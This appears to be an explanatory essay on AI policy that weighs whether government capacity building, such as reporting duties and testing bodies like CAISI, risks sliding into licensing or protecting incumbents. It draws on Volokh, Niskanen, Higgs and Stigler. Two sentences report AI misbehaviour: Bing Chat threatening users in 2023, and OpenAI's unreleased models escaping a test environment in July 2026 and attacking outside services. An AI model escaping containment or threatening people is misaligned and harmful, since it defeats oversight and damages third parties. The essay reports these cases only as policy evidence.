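# The foothold objection to no-regret AI capacity building

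## What capacity building is and why it is called no-regret

In AI governance, capacity building means giving a government the staff, information, tools and legal channels to understand and respond to AI, without yet restricting it. Developers may have to file reports, or a public body may test their models, but nobody needs permission to build or release anything. Supporters often call such steps no-regret measures, meaning that they are worth taking even if the danger they prepare for never arises. A low-regret measure may not be worth taking in that case, but little would be lost.

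The foothold objection is the claim that capacity building is not no-regret, because the institutions it creates make later restrictions or protection for large firms more likely. An agency created to monitor AI may outlive its original purpose and press for stronger powers. Or it may undergo regulatory capture, in which the firms a regulator oversees steer it towards their own interests, and end up protecting incumbents (established firms) from newcomers. Defenders of capacity building usually answer with safeguards: a sunset clause, which ends a law or programme on a set date unless the legislature renews it; a narrow mandate, which limits the tasks and powers a law or order gives the agency; and independence from politicians and industry.

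### From reports to licences

The most common form of capacity building is the reporting duty, a legal obligation on developers to give a government or the public information about models, safety practices or incidents. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to publish their policies for handling catastrophic risks. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law sets its own threshold. *Radical Optionality*, by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (Winter and Bullock, 2026), points out that the law essentially requires these companies to publish what they were already publishing voluntarily. It distinguishes publication, which lets outsiders check the information, from confidential reports to an agency, which can include details that would reveal trade secrets or help an attacker if published.

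An evaluation body is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or failures, with or without power to act on the results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government evaluation body without regulatory powers. It tests frontier models before release and can share its findings with its American counterpart, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and was renamed again, to CAISSI, in autumn 2026.

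Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it. A licensing-ready agency has the expertise and information to run such a scheme but no legal power to require licences. Nobody in this debate uses that as an official title, and the nearest example is an enlarged CAISI. Winter and Bullock want Congress to write the centre into statute and fund it "with an expanded mandate". A more detailed plan from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would give CAISI at least 84 million dollars a year, a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, and staff working inside the frontier companies. CAISI would also draft guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk and "if-then" commitments, under which a model that reaches a certain level of capability triggers a decision about mitigation or release. IFP explicitly does not ask the government or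 the companies to commit to any particular set of guidelines. An agency with all this would have almost everything it needs to license models except the legal power to refuse a release, which neither proposal would grant.

These measures sit on a scale that runs from gathering information to forbidding release.

| Step | What it involves | Can the government stop a release with it? |
|---|---|---|
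| Publication | Developers publish safety policies | No |
| Confidential reporting | Developers send an agency test results and security details | No |
| Auditing | An outsider checks a developer's safety plan and whether the developer follows it | No |
| Government testing | A public body examines the models itself | Not without a further power |
| Non-binding thresholds | An agency writes down how much risk is too much | No |
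| Substantive rules | The law limits what developers may do with a system | Yes, for the uses it names |
| Licensing | Building or releasing a model is unlawful without permission | Yes |
| Moratorium | The law forbids the activity outright | Yes |

The auditor in the third row could be an independent verification organisation, which is a private body that the government approves or licenses to assess a developer's safety practices. The developer itself would not need a licence.

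Capacity building stops short of substantive rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) draws a similar line between process regulation, which governs how developers go about their work, and substantive regulation, which limits what they can do with their systems. The paper compares this to food regulation, where a nutrition label is a process rule and a ban on an ingredient is a substantive one. It lists 15 process measures for AI, including public AI institutes, a register of frontier models, third-party risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

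### The case for starting early

Supporters' central argument is that a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late to respond in proportion. Winter and Bullock say that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure ways to test models and share results, and drafting lawful but flexible powers take years, while AI capabilities can change in months. They note that AI companies can pay orders of magnitude more than a public agency, and that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They also use a Californian bill, SB 1047, to show how quickly a rule can become outdated. The bill, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed, covered models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost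 less than six million. If the bill had become law, changing the 100 million dollar threshold would have taken a new act.

Winter and Bullock give these reasons to expect long lead times, but they do not measure how long it took to set up any actual agency. The DeepSeek example is more relevant to how quickly a statute becomes outdated than to how long an institution takes to build. The hiring problem is the strongest part of the argument because money alone does not fix it. Winter and Bullock add that American government hiring procedures are outdated, and that European ones suffer from delay and from pressure to balance nationalities.

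Another argument is that information is useful whatever AI turns out to be. Casper and colleagues make this argument against politicians and researchers who call for "evidence-based AI policy", meaning that governments should not adopt highly committal rules without compelling evidence of harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave this kind of reason for vetoing SB 1047. Casper and colleagues object that the companies who might face regulation hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched the system and never published a report on the failure. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff may later read the document aloud in court. So a government that waits for evidence before requiring disclosure may wait indefinitely. Casper and colleagues conclude that a lack of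 evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules, such as disclosure requirements, quickly.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since the worst case is that a company fills in forms the regulator never meant it to. Winter and Bullock give a similar estimate for a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden and abandoned after President Trump revoked the underlying order. By their estimate, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Both estimates cover only paperwork. Casper and colleagues also judge the burden negligible relative to a long list of societal-scale risks, which will not persuade a reader who thinks those risks are imaginary. For that reader, the reports must be useful in some other way, such as by exposing ordinary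 failures. Existing laws only partly ensure that such failures are exposed. According to IFP, neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 incident in which its unreleased models escaped a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face.

Supporters also argue that a government with better information about AI has more choices. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes IFP's proposals as giving countries, especially the United States, more options. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he has a stake in which options they choose. IFP worries that if serious harm appears before anyone has prepared, political leaders will face an angry public with few options. It expects them to resort to crude measures, and cites a recently proposed ban on AI data centres as an example.

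### Radical optionality and the 23 recommendations

Winter and Bullock have turned these arguments into a general strategy. Radical optionality means avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. It rests on four assumptions:

- there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution;
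- nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them;
- a technology with that much military significance will inevitably need some government oversight;
- the institutions for that oversight take years to build.

Their measures include reporting duties, whistleblower protection, channels for sharing information between agencies and allies, model testing, better hiring, and security standards to prevent model theft. They would let agencies update legal definitions, so that a threshold like the one in SB 1047 could be changed without waiting for a legislature. They oppose blocking state AI laws until there is a federal law to replace them. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could turn those against its own citizens.

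The word "radical" refers to the resources involved. Winter and Bullock think governments should commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to this preparation, and that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted could still be well worth funding. But they would not accept measures that hinder innovation more than negligibly. They concede that most of their proposals would be redundant if AI progress levels off. Bullock (2026), in a shorter statement of the idea, does not try to persuade readers who are certain that advanced AI is hype.

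IFP's plan is more modest about money. Tim Fist, Saif Khan and their co-authors published it in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" AI research that AI systems themselves carry out. The authors were unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, partly because a government might regulate badly. In a companion article, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, explain that they therefore wanted preparation to be as targeted and low-regret as possible, and they set five conditions. A measure should:

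1. target only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harms;
2. minimise any slowdown in the spread of existing AI capabilities, and ideally speed it up;
3. impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
5. avoid establishing a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a small set of companies.

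The "or" in the third condition lets the list include both no-regret and low-regret measures. A measure that has clear benefits even if AI is harmless can be no-regret, while one that merely costs little is low-regret. The fifth condition adopts the foothold objection as a design rule, so the worry is taken seriously in the best-known list of low-regret measures. The dispute is over whether a given apparatus is "likely to be misused."

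Several of the 23 recommendations are restrictions rather than capacity building. They would tighten export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, which would restrict sales abroad, though not necessarily AI development at home. A reader can accept the case for a better-funded CAISI without accepting these controls.

### What the doubters accept

The no-regret label is easier to defend because support for these measures isn't limited to people who expect catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, calls a group of policies "no regret", including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, more technical expertise in government, adverse event reporting and whistleblower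 protection. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They don't think licences to build or distribute powerful AI meet this test. They class such licences with attempts to stop the technology from spreading, which they think would fail, concentrate the market, and require ever harsher enforcement as training got cheaper.

In November 2025 the pair joined three authors of "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two groups are far apart on the future. The "AI 2027" authors gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything a top human can do; Narayanan and Kapoor expect that in 50 years there will still be many jobs that people do better. Yet all five accept that:

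- the law or some other authority should require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety measures;
- independent auditors should regularly assess the safety of AI systems during training and at the end of it;
- whistleblowers and independent researchers need stronger protection;
- governments should build the expertise to track AI, and can play a role in evaluating models, especially where national security is at stake;
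- rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for them.

The proposal extends as far as auditing and government testing on the scale above. Its regular audits go well beyond what SB 53 requires, although it doesn't specify who would compel them. It does not endorse licensing, or any agency with power to block a release. Casper and colleagues had named Narayanan and Kapoor among the researchers whose demand for evidence might delay useful rules, but the two sides want much the same laws on reporting duties.

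Support from the free-market side is narrower. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) says in its standfirst that CAISI has "the right focus" but needs more capacity. The magazine belongs to the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The article supports a stronger evaluation body with its present mission, whereas Winter and Bullock want the mandate to grow along with the budget. The think tank also recognizes risks from AI. The summary of the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* warns against overly broad or restrictive rules but also calls for a serious reckoning with AI's dangers to national security.

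### What the label assumes

To distinguish the labels, let *C* be the cost of a measure, *B*₀ its benefit if AI never becomes dangerous, *B*₁ its benefit if AI does become dangerous, and *p* the probability that it does.

- The measure is no-regret if *B*₀ > *C*.
- It is low-regret if *C* − *B*₀ is small.
- It is merely worthwhile if *pB*₁ + (1 − *p*)*B*₀ > *C*.

Both labels are politically attractive because the probability *p* does not appear in the first two lines, so people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the measure. It does appear in the third line, where Winter and Bullock's case for near-unlimited spending belongs. If a measure has a 5% chance of producing a benefit and is otherwise wasted, the benefit must exceed twenty times the cost. Winter and Bullock think it easily would, and they may be right, but they give no reason to agree to someone who puts the chance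 at one in a million. Adequate funding for CAISI is at least low-regret on IFP's figures. Reporting duties have the best claim to be no-regret, since Narayanan and Kapoor want them even though they doubt the danger.

All three lines leave out the possibility that a measure may change what the government does afterwards. Let *e* be the added escalation risk, which is how much the measure raises the probability of later unjustified restriction, compared with not adopting it. If such a restriction would cost society *L*, the test for a no-regret measure becomes *B*₀ > *C* + *eL*. Because *C* is so small, even a small *e* can matter. If an unjustified restriction would cost $100 billion (an invented figure), an added risk of one in a thousand would be an expected loss of $100 million, more than the annual budget that IFP proposes for CAISI.

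Supporters do not claim that *e* is zero. Winter and Bullock grant that a regulator with a hammer may "hallucinate nails" and that they cannot rule out abuse, but they reply that reports, tests and hiring are not powers that lend themselves to abuse, and that elected politicians can oversee the agencies. Casper and colleagues call regulatory creep real. They argue that if process rules lead to substantive ones, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. That is a good answer where the information justifies the restriction, but a weaker one where an agency reads ambiguous results in favour of its own growth, or where a threshold that bound nobody becomes the obvious number to put in a statute. Caputo (2025), who favours more regulatory capacity, wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the US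 AI Safety Institute had so far mostly run evaluations with companies, "but its work forms the basis of future regulation".

The no-regret label assumes that capacity will change what governments do if AI proves dangerous, and will not change what they do if it doesn't. Supporters cannot say that capacity changes nothing at all, because an option has value only if someone may use it.

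## The objection that small powers grow into restrictions

Critics who think the added escalation risk is too large to ignore rarely object to all reporting or testing, and several would accept quite a lot of both. They disagree with supporters about what a legislature or an agency is likely to do after the first measure is in place.

### Who makes the objection, and to what

AI companies raised this objection against a reporting duty in 2025, when California was considering SB 53. The bill was milder than the one Governor Newsom had vetoed the year before, but Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies opposed it as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned lawmakers that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. CEQA looked like a simple requirement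 that development should not harm the environment, but in Albergotti's telling it left the state unable to do much without long legal battles. The comparison supports the objection well, because CEQA had this effect without a second, harsher law. But it depends on who can sue. Opponents of a building project can go to court under CEQA, whereas outsiders cannot sue under a reporting law that only a public prosecutor can enforce. Anthropic supported SB 53 on the ground that it would formalise what the company and its competitors already did.

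Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, worries most about licensing. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported his view that licensing could stifle innovation, and that a government would need "Orwellian" levels of surveillance to stop people training frontier models without a permit. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) proposed that Congress respond to premature AI regulation with a moratorium. He is open to some reporting, though. In R Street Institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he warns that sweeping disclosure mandates can backfire and produce information of little use, but he thinks a focused scheme for critical incidents could strike the right balance. This is similar to the incident reporting that Casper and colleagues want.

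Two other free-market groups make related complaints. Reason Foundation's *New York’s stalled AI bill would have blurred the line* concerns a proposal that would have made developers publish every web address their crawlers had accessed. Engineers rarely keep such logs, so the duty could have been a barrier to entry by itself, with no later step needed. In the no-regret test, this complaint is about the cost *C*, not *e*. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* criticises proposals for a federal AI agency and for licensing because their advocates have not shown what problem they would solve, and argues that regulators should demonstrate a problem before choosing a remedy. This isn't quite the foothold objection either, but it leads to it, because an agency whose founders never defined the problem has no obvious point at which its work is done.

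The most careful version comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who support transparency rules and can hardly be accused of opposing all oversight. In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. It answers the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had asked whether AI is a normal technology, and they took him to favour extraordinary limits on what companies may release. For Narayanan and Kapoor, "extraordinary" is a matter of degree, and it depends on three things:

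- whether the government restricts an activity because of harm it anticipates, when nobody has demonstrated the harm and a less restrictive remedy may exist;
- whether the restriction burdens people who are not directly responsible, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse;
- whether the executive acts alone, through emergency declarations or executive orders, and so bypasses normal democratic procedure.

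The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Narayanan and Kapoor then describe how restrictions escalate because the early ones fail. If a government tries to keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation, people can soon get it from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which are, by their estimate, only months behind the best closed ones. To prevent this, the government must restrict open-weight models, then limit online access to capable models, then license releases. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask advocates of strong intervention where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for each new model or limit the movement of researchers between countries. If advocates cannot answer, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the demands to grow along with the technology. They also expect the next powerful digital technology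 to raise the same questions, which would turn a targeted exception into a permanent expansion of government power.

They do not aim this argument at capacity building. They place voluntary testing before release "relatively low on the scale of extraordinary interventions", and think it could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. A legislated reporting duty would seem to rank lower still, since it forbids nothing and goes through the normal process. Supporters of a licensing-ready agency still need to answer the question about stopping. IFP's fifth condition, against any apparatus that a government is likely to misuse, is a partial answer, but it does not set a stopping point.

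### How a first step can help a second

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) tries to replace the metaphor of the slope with particular mechanisms. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. That increase is the added escalation risk. He argues that a clear line between A and B is no protection, because other voters, legislators and judges may not choose to stop there. He lists six possible routes from gun registration to confiscation and finds only two of them fairly plausible. Registration lets the government know which houses to search, and it may give the police legal grounds for searching them. Because some routes are much more plausible than others, a critic has to specify the route and can't just say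 that registration "sends a signal".

One measure can make the next one cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20% of voters want none, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. But 30% of those who want cameras of either kind would vote against them because of the cost. Cameras with face recognition would therefore get only 42% of the vote, while cameras alone get 56% and pass. Once the cameras are installed, their cost is no longer a reason to vote no, and adding face recognition gets 60%. The voters who wanted cameras without face recognition helped pass the first proposal and end up with the result they like least, though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

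For AI, the equivalent of the cameras would be trained testers, secure facilities and agreed benchmarks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for the voluntary testing of new frontier models. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), a sympathetic article from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises the same section as groundwork for a workable mandatory system.

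Volokh describes a related route, which he calls enforcement need. Some voters would prefer no rule, but they would rather have a strict rule than one that people ignore. When people ignore a weak rule, those voters start to support strict enforcement. This could happen with Narayanan and Kapoor's leaking restrictions, or with a voluntary test that one large developer declined to take.

A law can also change what people believe. Most voters have no time to investigate whether the drug peyote is dangerous, so they may reasonably infer from the ban that Congress consulted experts and found that it was. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where the subject is complex, where people lack firm opinions and where they trust the legal system. AI policy meets the first two conditions well. A Californian who learns that the state makes developers publish policies on catastrophic risk may conclude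 that the risk is real, and then become more open to licensing. Volokh expects the effect to be weaker where the public sees a law as a deal for special interests. If voters thought that reporting duties existed to protect large firms, they would be less likely to take those duties as evidence of danger.

New programmes give some people a reason to want them to continue. Volokh gives the example of a bureaucracy that the legislature meant to keep small, but whose employees and beneficiaries then press for its growth. With AI, those people would include the agency's testers and also the staff of any independent verification organisations, who would earn more if more developers needed audits. Large developers might join them for different reasons.

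Momentum depends on what legislators believe about each other's power. They seldom know how many votes they will lose by taking a position, so they treat a movement's last result as evidence of its strength. After the US House passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, supporters declared that the gun lobby had lost its hold on Congress and looked forward to further laws. A legislator who watched California pass SB 53 a year after the SB 1047 veto might similarly decide that opposing AI safety bills had become risky, without thinking any better of the bills. Advocates also rarely disband after a win. Now that voluntary testing is in place, Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for upgrading it to mandatory review before release, which CAISI or independent verification organisations could carry out.

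Finally, a change may be too small for anyone to fight. Voters ignore it, reporters do not want to cover each amendment in a long series, and politicians who resist look petty. An AI reporting law could grow this way through an extra field on a form, a shorter deadline, a lower threshold and then a required test. Winter and Bullock propose letting agencies update legal definitions, which keeps rules current but could also widen them. This would make the steps even smaller, since the legislature would not have to vote on them.

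Volokh doesn't estimate how often the mechanisms in his catalogue operate, and he says the research needed to do so is difficult. He also concentrates on legislatures and courts, while a good deal of AI capacity building happens in the executive branch. He does suggest ways to keep A from leading to B. A constitutional right can block B in advance, which makes A safer to support. A bargain in which each side wins something prevents either from gaining momentum, and a federal bill that combined reporting duties with limits on state AI laws might work this way. Without such safeguards, he warns, a good measure can fail because enough people fear what it might lead to. Supporters of capacity building therefore have their own reason to take the objection seriously.

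### Agencies that want to grow and powers that stay

The economist William Niskanen supplied a motive for the agency itself. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he assumed that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget, because pay, standing and influence tend to rise with it. The agency knows what its work costs. The legislature mostly doesn't, and has to take or leave the package on offer. In a simple version of the model, each unit of work costs *c* and the legislature values the *q*th unit at *a* − *bq*. The best amount is the one at which the last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

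*q* = (*a* − *c*)/*b*

But the agency can go on adding work until the total value, *aq* − *bq*²/2, only just covers the total cost, *cq*. That happens at

*q* = 2(*a* − *c*)/*b*

which is twice the best amount.

An evaluation body fits Niskanen's assumption about information fairly well. Its staff know far better than Congress how many tests an AI model needs, and they help define what counts as an alarming result. But the agency Niskanen describes wants more money, which is different from wanting power over developers. CAISI could run twice as many tests as anyone needs and never ask to block a release. Much of the demand for more funding also comes from outside the agency. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at 15 million dollars and claims that observers across the political spectrum think it too small, whereas the agency Niskanen describes has more money than it needs.

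Robert Higgs, an economic historian, gives a different reason to expect permanence. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* argued that the American federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the two world wars and the Great Depression. Much of the added power went away after each crisis, but never all of it. Higgs calls this the ratchet effect, and his Econlib entry gives New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, as an example. A Mises Institute article on Higgs adds that officials copied the charters of many New Deal agencies mostly verbatim from those of First World War predecessors. It concludes that an organisation's capabilities may lie dormant until the right circumstances arise and then expand suddenly, which is very nearly the foothold objection to a licensing-ready agency.

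The ratchet effect is hard to test. The Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021) quotes an interview in which Higgs compares government after a crisis with the level it would have reached without the crisis, which nobody can observe. Spending and staff numbers are at least recorded, but Higgs complains in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that there are no comparable data on changes in the government's scope and power.

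Restrictions are sometimes lifted. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed back doors into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive eventually undid the restrictions. But the same essay also notes that terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance.

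If the ratchet applies to AI, testing arrangements made during the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, whose skill at finding security flaws worried Washington in April 2026, will outlast that alarm. But supporters of capacity building can use Higgs's argument too. If the powers that governments seize in a panic tend to stay, which ones they seize matters a great deal, and IFP argues for preparing early because an unprepared government will choose crude ones.

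Each mechanism predicts something that a historian or a pollster could look for:

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | A mandatory scheme takes over the staff, tests and thresholds of a voluntary one | Mandates arrive just as often where no voluntary scheme came first |
| Changed beliefs | Support for licensing rises after a reporting law, mostly among people without firm views | Opinion moves equally in places without the law |
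| New constituency | Agency staff and paid auditors lobby for wider duties | They ask only for funds or clearer rules |
| Momentum | Bolder bills follow a win, with votes from legislators whose own views are unchanged | Interest in further bills falls after a win |
| Small steps | Minor amendments add up to something the legislature once rejected | Major changes come in a single contested vote |
| Budget-seeking | An agency's requests outgrow its workload | Outsiders have to press for its growth |
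| Ratchet | Emergency powers outlast the emergency | Courts or legislatures remove them |

### How much added risk is too much

An invented example separates the label from the measure. Suppose AI is harmless. The measure costs 1 and has side benefits of 2, say because the reports expose ordinary failures. A later unjustified restriction would cost 100. The measure's value in this harmless world is then

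2 − 1 − 100*e*

which is zero when *e* is 1%. Above that, the measure is not no-regret.

Now give danger a probability of 10%, and suppose that if the danger is real the measure brings a net benefit of 50. Its expected value is

0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (1 − 100*e*) = 5.9 − 90*e*

which stays positive until *e* reaches about 6.6%. Between 1% and 6.6%, then, the foothold objection defeats the no-regret label without defeating the measure. At 3%, for instance, the measure loses 2 in the harmless world but still has an expected value of 3.2.

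The limit moves a long way with one's estimate of the danger.

| Probability that AI is dangerous | Largest added risk at which the measure still breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 51% |

Losing the "no-regret" label would matter even to people who keep the measure. If the added risk is 3%, someone who puts the danger at 1% should oppose the measure and someone who puts it at 10% should support it, so they would again have to argue about how large the danger is, which they could avoid while the measure counted as no-regret.

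These numbers are made up, and the conclusion depends heavily on how much harm a restriction would do. If that harm were 1,000, the two limits would fall to 0.1% and about 0.66%. A restriction that a court struck down after two years would do much less harm than one that lasted for decades, so the ease of repeal affects the answer as much as the chance of slipping does.

### The risk that the measure adds

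The main logical reply to the objection is that *e* is a difference, *r*₁ − *r*₀, where *r*₁ is the probability of an unjustified restriction with the measure and *r*₀ the probability without it. Evidence that restrictions are likely bears only on *r*₁. If *r*₁ is 30% and *r*₀ is 28%, the measure adds two percentage points, so in the example it is no longer no-regret but is still worth having at a 10% chance of danger. If *r*₀ is instead 10%, the measure adds twenty points and is neither no-regret nor worth having at that chance of danger. Neither side has to show that a slide into restrictions is impossible or certain. Rizzo and Whitman (2003) argue in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that one step on a slope makes the next more likely, not inevitable.

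It is often hard to tell what *r*₀ was. When Trump signed the June 2026 order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that voluntary review could become a "de facto gatekeeping regime". By 26 June the policy analyst Dean Ball believed that it had. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he pointed out that the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest frontier model, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Ball did not object to testing itself. According to the James Madison Institute, he and Kevin Frazier had earlier proposed that developers voluntarily share new models with CAISI before release.

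If the voluntary scheme led to Fable's withdrawal, it did so in less than a month. But the administration used export controls to remove Fable, as the Center for American Progress notes, and the government had those controls long before the order. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* also reports that officials had considered a licensing regime before they settled on voluntary testing. We can't tell from the sequence of events whether the same officials would have withdrawn Fable without the order. The order's contribution to *e* was close to zero if they would have, and larger if the testing arrangement gave them the confidence or the contacts to act.

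Adopting A can even make B less likely. Volokh grants that refusing A may help bring about B, for instance if voters turn against the people who blocked a modest step. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends voluntary testing by CAISI, arguing that it would let the administration reach its goals without coercive authority. If that is right, opponents of licensing should want CAISI to be competent.

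## The objection that new duties protect the largest firms

Critics also worry that a duty can protect incumbents even if it forbids nothing. This can happen through regulatory capture. It can also happen under an honest regulator if only large firms can afford to comply, in which case the damage begins as soon as the duty takes effect.

### How firms come to steer a regulator

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, so existing firms do better if the state keeps newcomers out. Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate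 truckers had fallen for decades, even though the freight they carried had grown enormously and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

Producers tend to win these contests because they are easier to organise. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a small group can share the cost of lobbying more easily than millions of consumers can. The frontier developers are a very small group, and each has a lot to gain or lose from how a threshold or a test is worded, while companies not yet founded cannot lobby.

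Stigler's admirers do not accept everything he claimed. Another ProMarket essay lists five core weaknesses in his article, beginning with the claim that regulation serves the industry "as a rule". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though the idea is now closely identified with him.

His examples also depend on a power that AI evaluation bodies lack. The airline board could refuse a certificate, but CAISI cannot block a model's release, so a company that captured CAISI could not use it to shut out a competitor. The company might still influence the tests and draft thresholds that a later law would adopt. The harm from capturing a body without powers therefore belongs mostly in *e*, the added escalation risk, because it occurs only if the body later gains those powers.

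Stigler also noticed that small firms often have more influence over regulation than they have in the market. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers would similarly favour small firms, and Stigler's theory gives some reason to expect one.

### When compliance costs the small firm more

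*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a firm can profit by increasing its competitors' costs, even if none of them goes out of business. A mandatory product standard may exclude a rival at almost no cost to a dominant firm, whereas cutting prices to drive that rival out loses money immediately.

Their condition is that the price at which the dominant firm can sell its existing output must rise by more than its own average cost. Let *σ* be its market share. Let *ε* be the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%, and let *ε*ₛ be the corresponding figure for how much more the smaller firms supply. If a rule adds one dollar to the smaller firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), the price rises by

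(1 − *σ*)*ε*ₛ / [(1 − *σ*)*ε*ₛ + *ε*]

dollars. With a market share of 60% and both elasticities equal to 1, that is 0.4/1.4, or about 29 cents. The dominant firm would gain from any such rule that raised its own average cost by less than 29 cents.

Most AI reporting duties work differently, because a safety report costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. A fixed cost like this raises a firm's average cost but not the cost of serving one more user. Salop and Scheffman point out that a large enough increase in average cost makes some competitors leave and stops others from entering.

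Suppose one developer has a revenue of $10 billion a year and another has $20 million.

| Fixed cost per year | Share of the large firm's revenue | Share of the small firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.0005% | 0.25% |
| $2 million | 0.02% | 10% |
| $20 million | 0.2% | 100% |

The small firm's burden is 500 times heavier in every row, but the threat to the firm depends on how much of its revenue the duty takes. Hardly any company would close over a quarter of one per cent of its revenue, whereas 10% could easily exceed its profit margin. If a reporting duty amounts to one email every few months, as Winter and Bullock estimated for the abandoned federal rule, it would cost the amount in the top row or less. A duty that requires a permanent compliance team and an annual audit could belong in the second row.

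A measure's cost, *C*, includes lost competition even when the measure is a good one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules which improve health or safety on balance can still reduce competition. For example, an established company can prove that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than a small one can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

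### The accusations against OpenAI and Anthropic

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences. Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies coming to Congress to plead for regulation. Many developers of open models disliked the proposal, since a licence is hard to reconcile with software that anyone can download and modify. Altman said that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was releasing open-weight models at the time, so it had a commercial interest too.

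Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. If his original proposal was a plan to shut out competitors, OpenAI gave it up before any legislature acted on it. The change also shows that a company's support for licensing in principle is weak evidence of what it will support in a bill.

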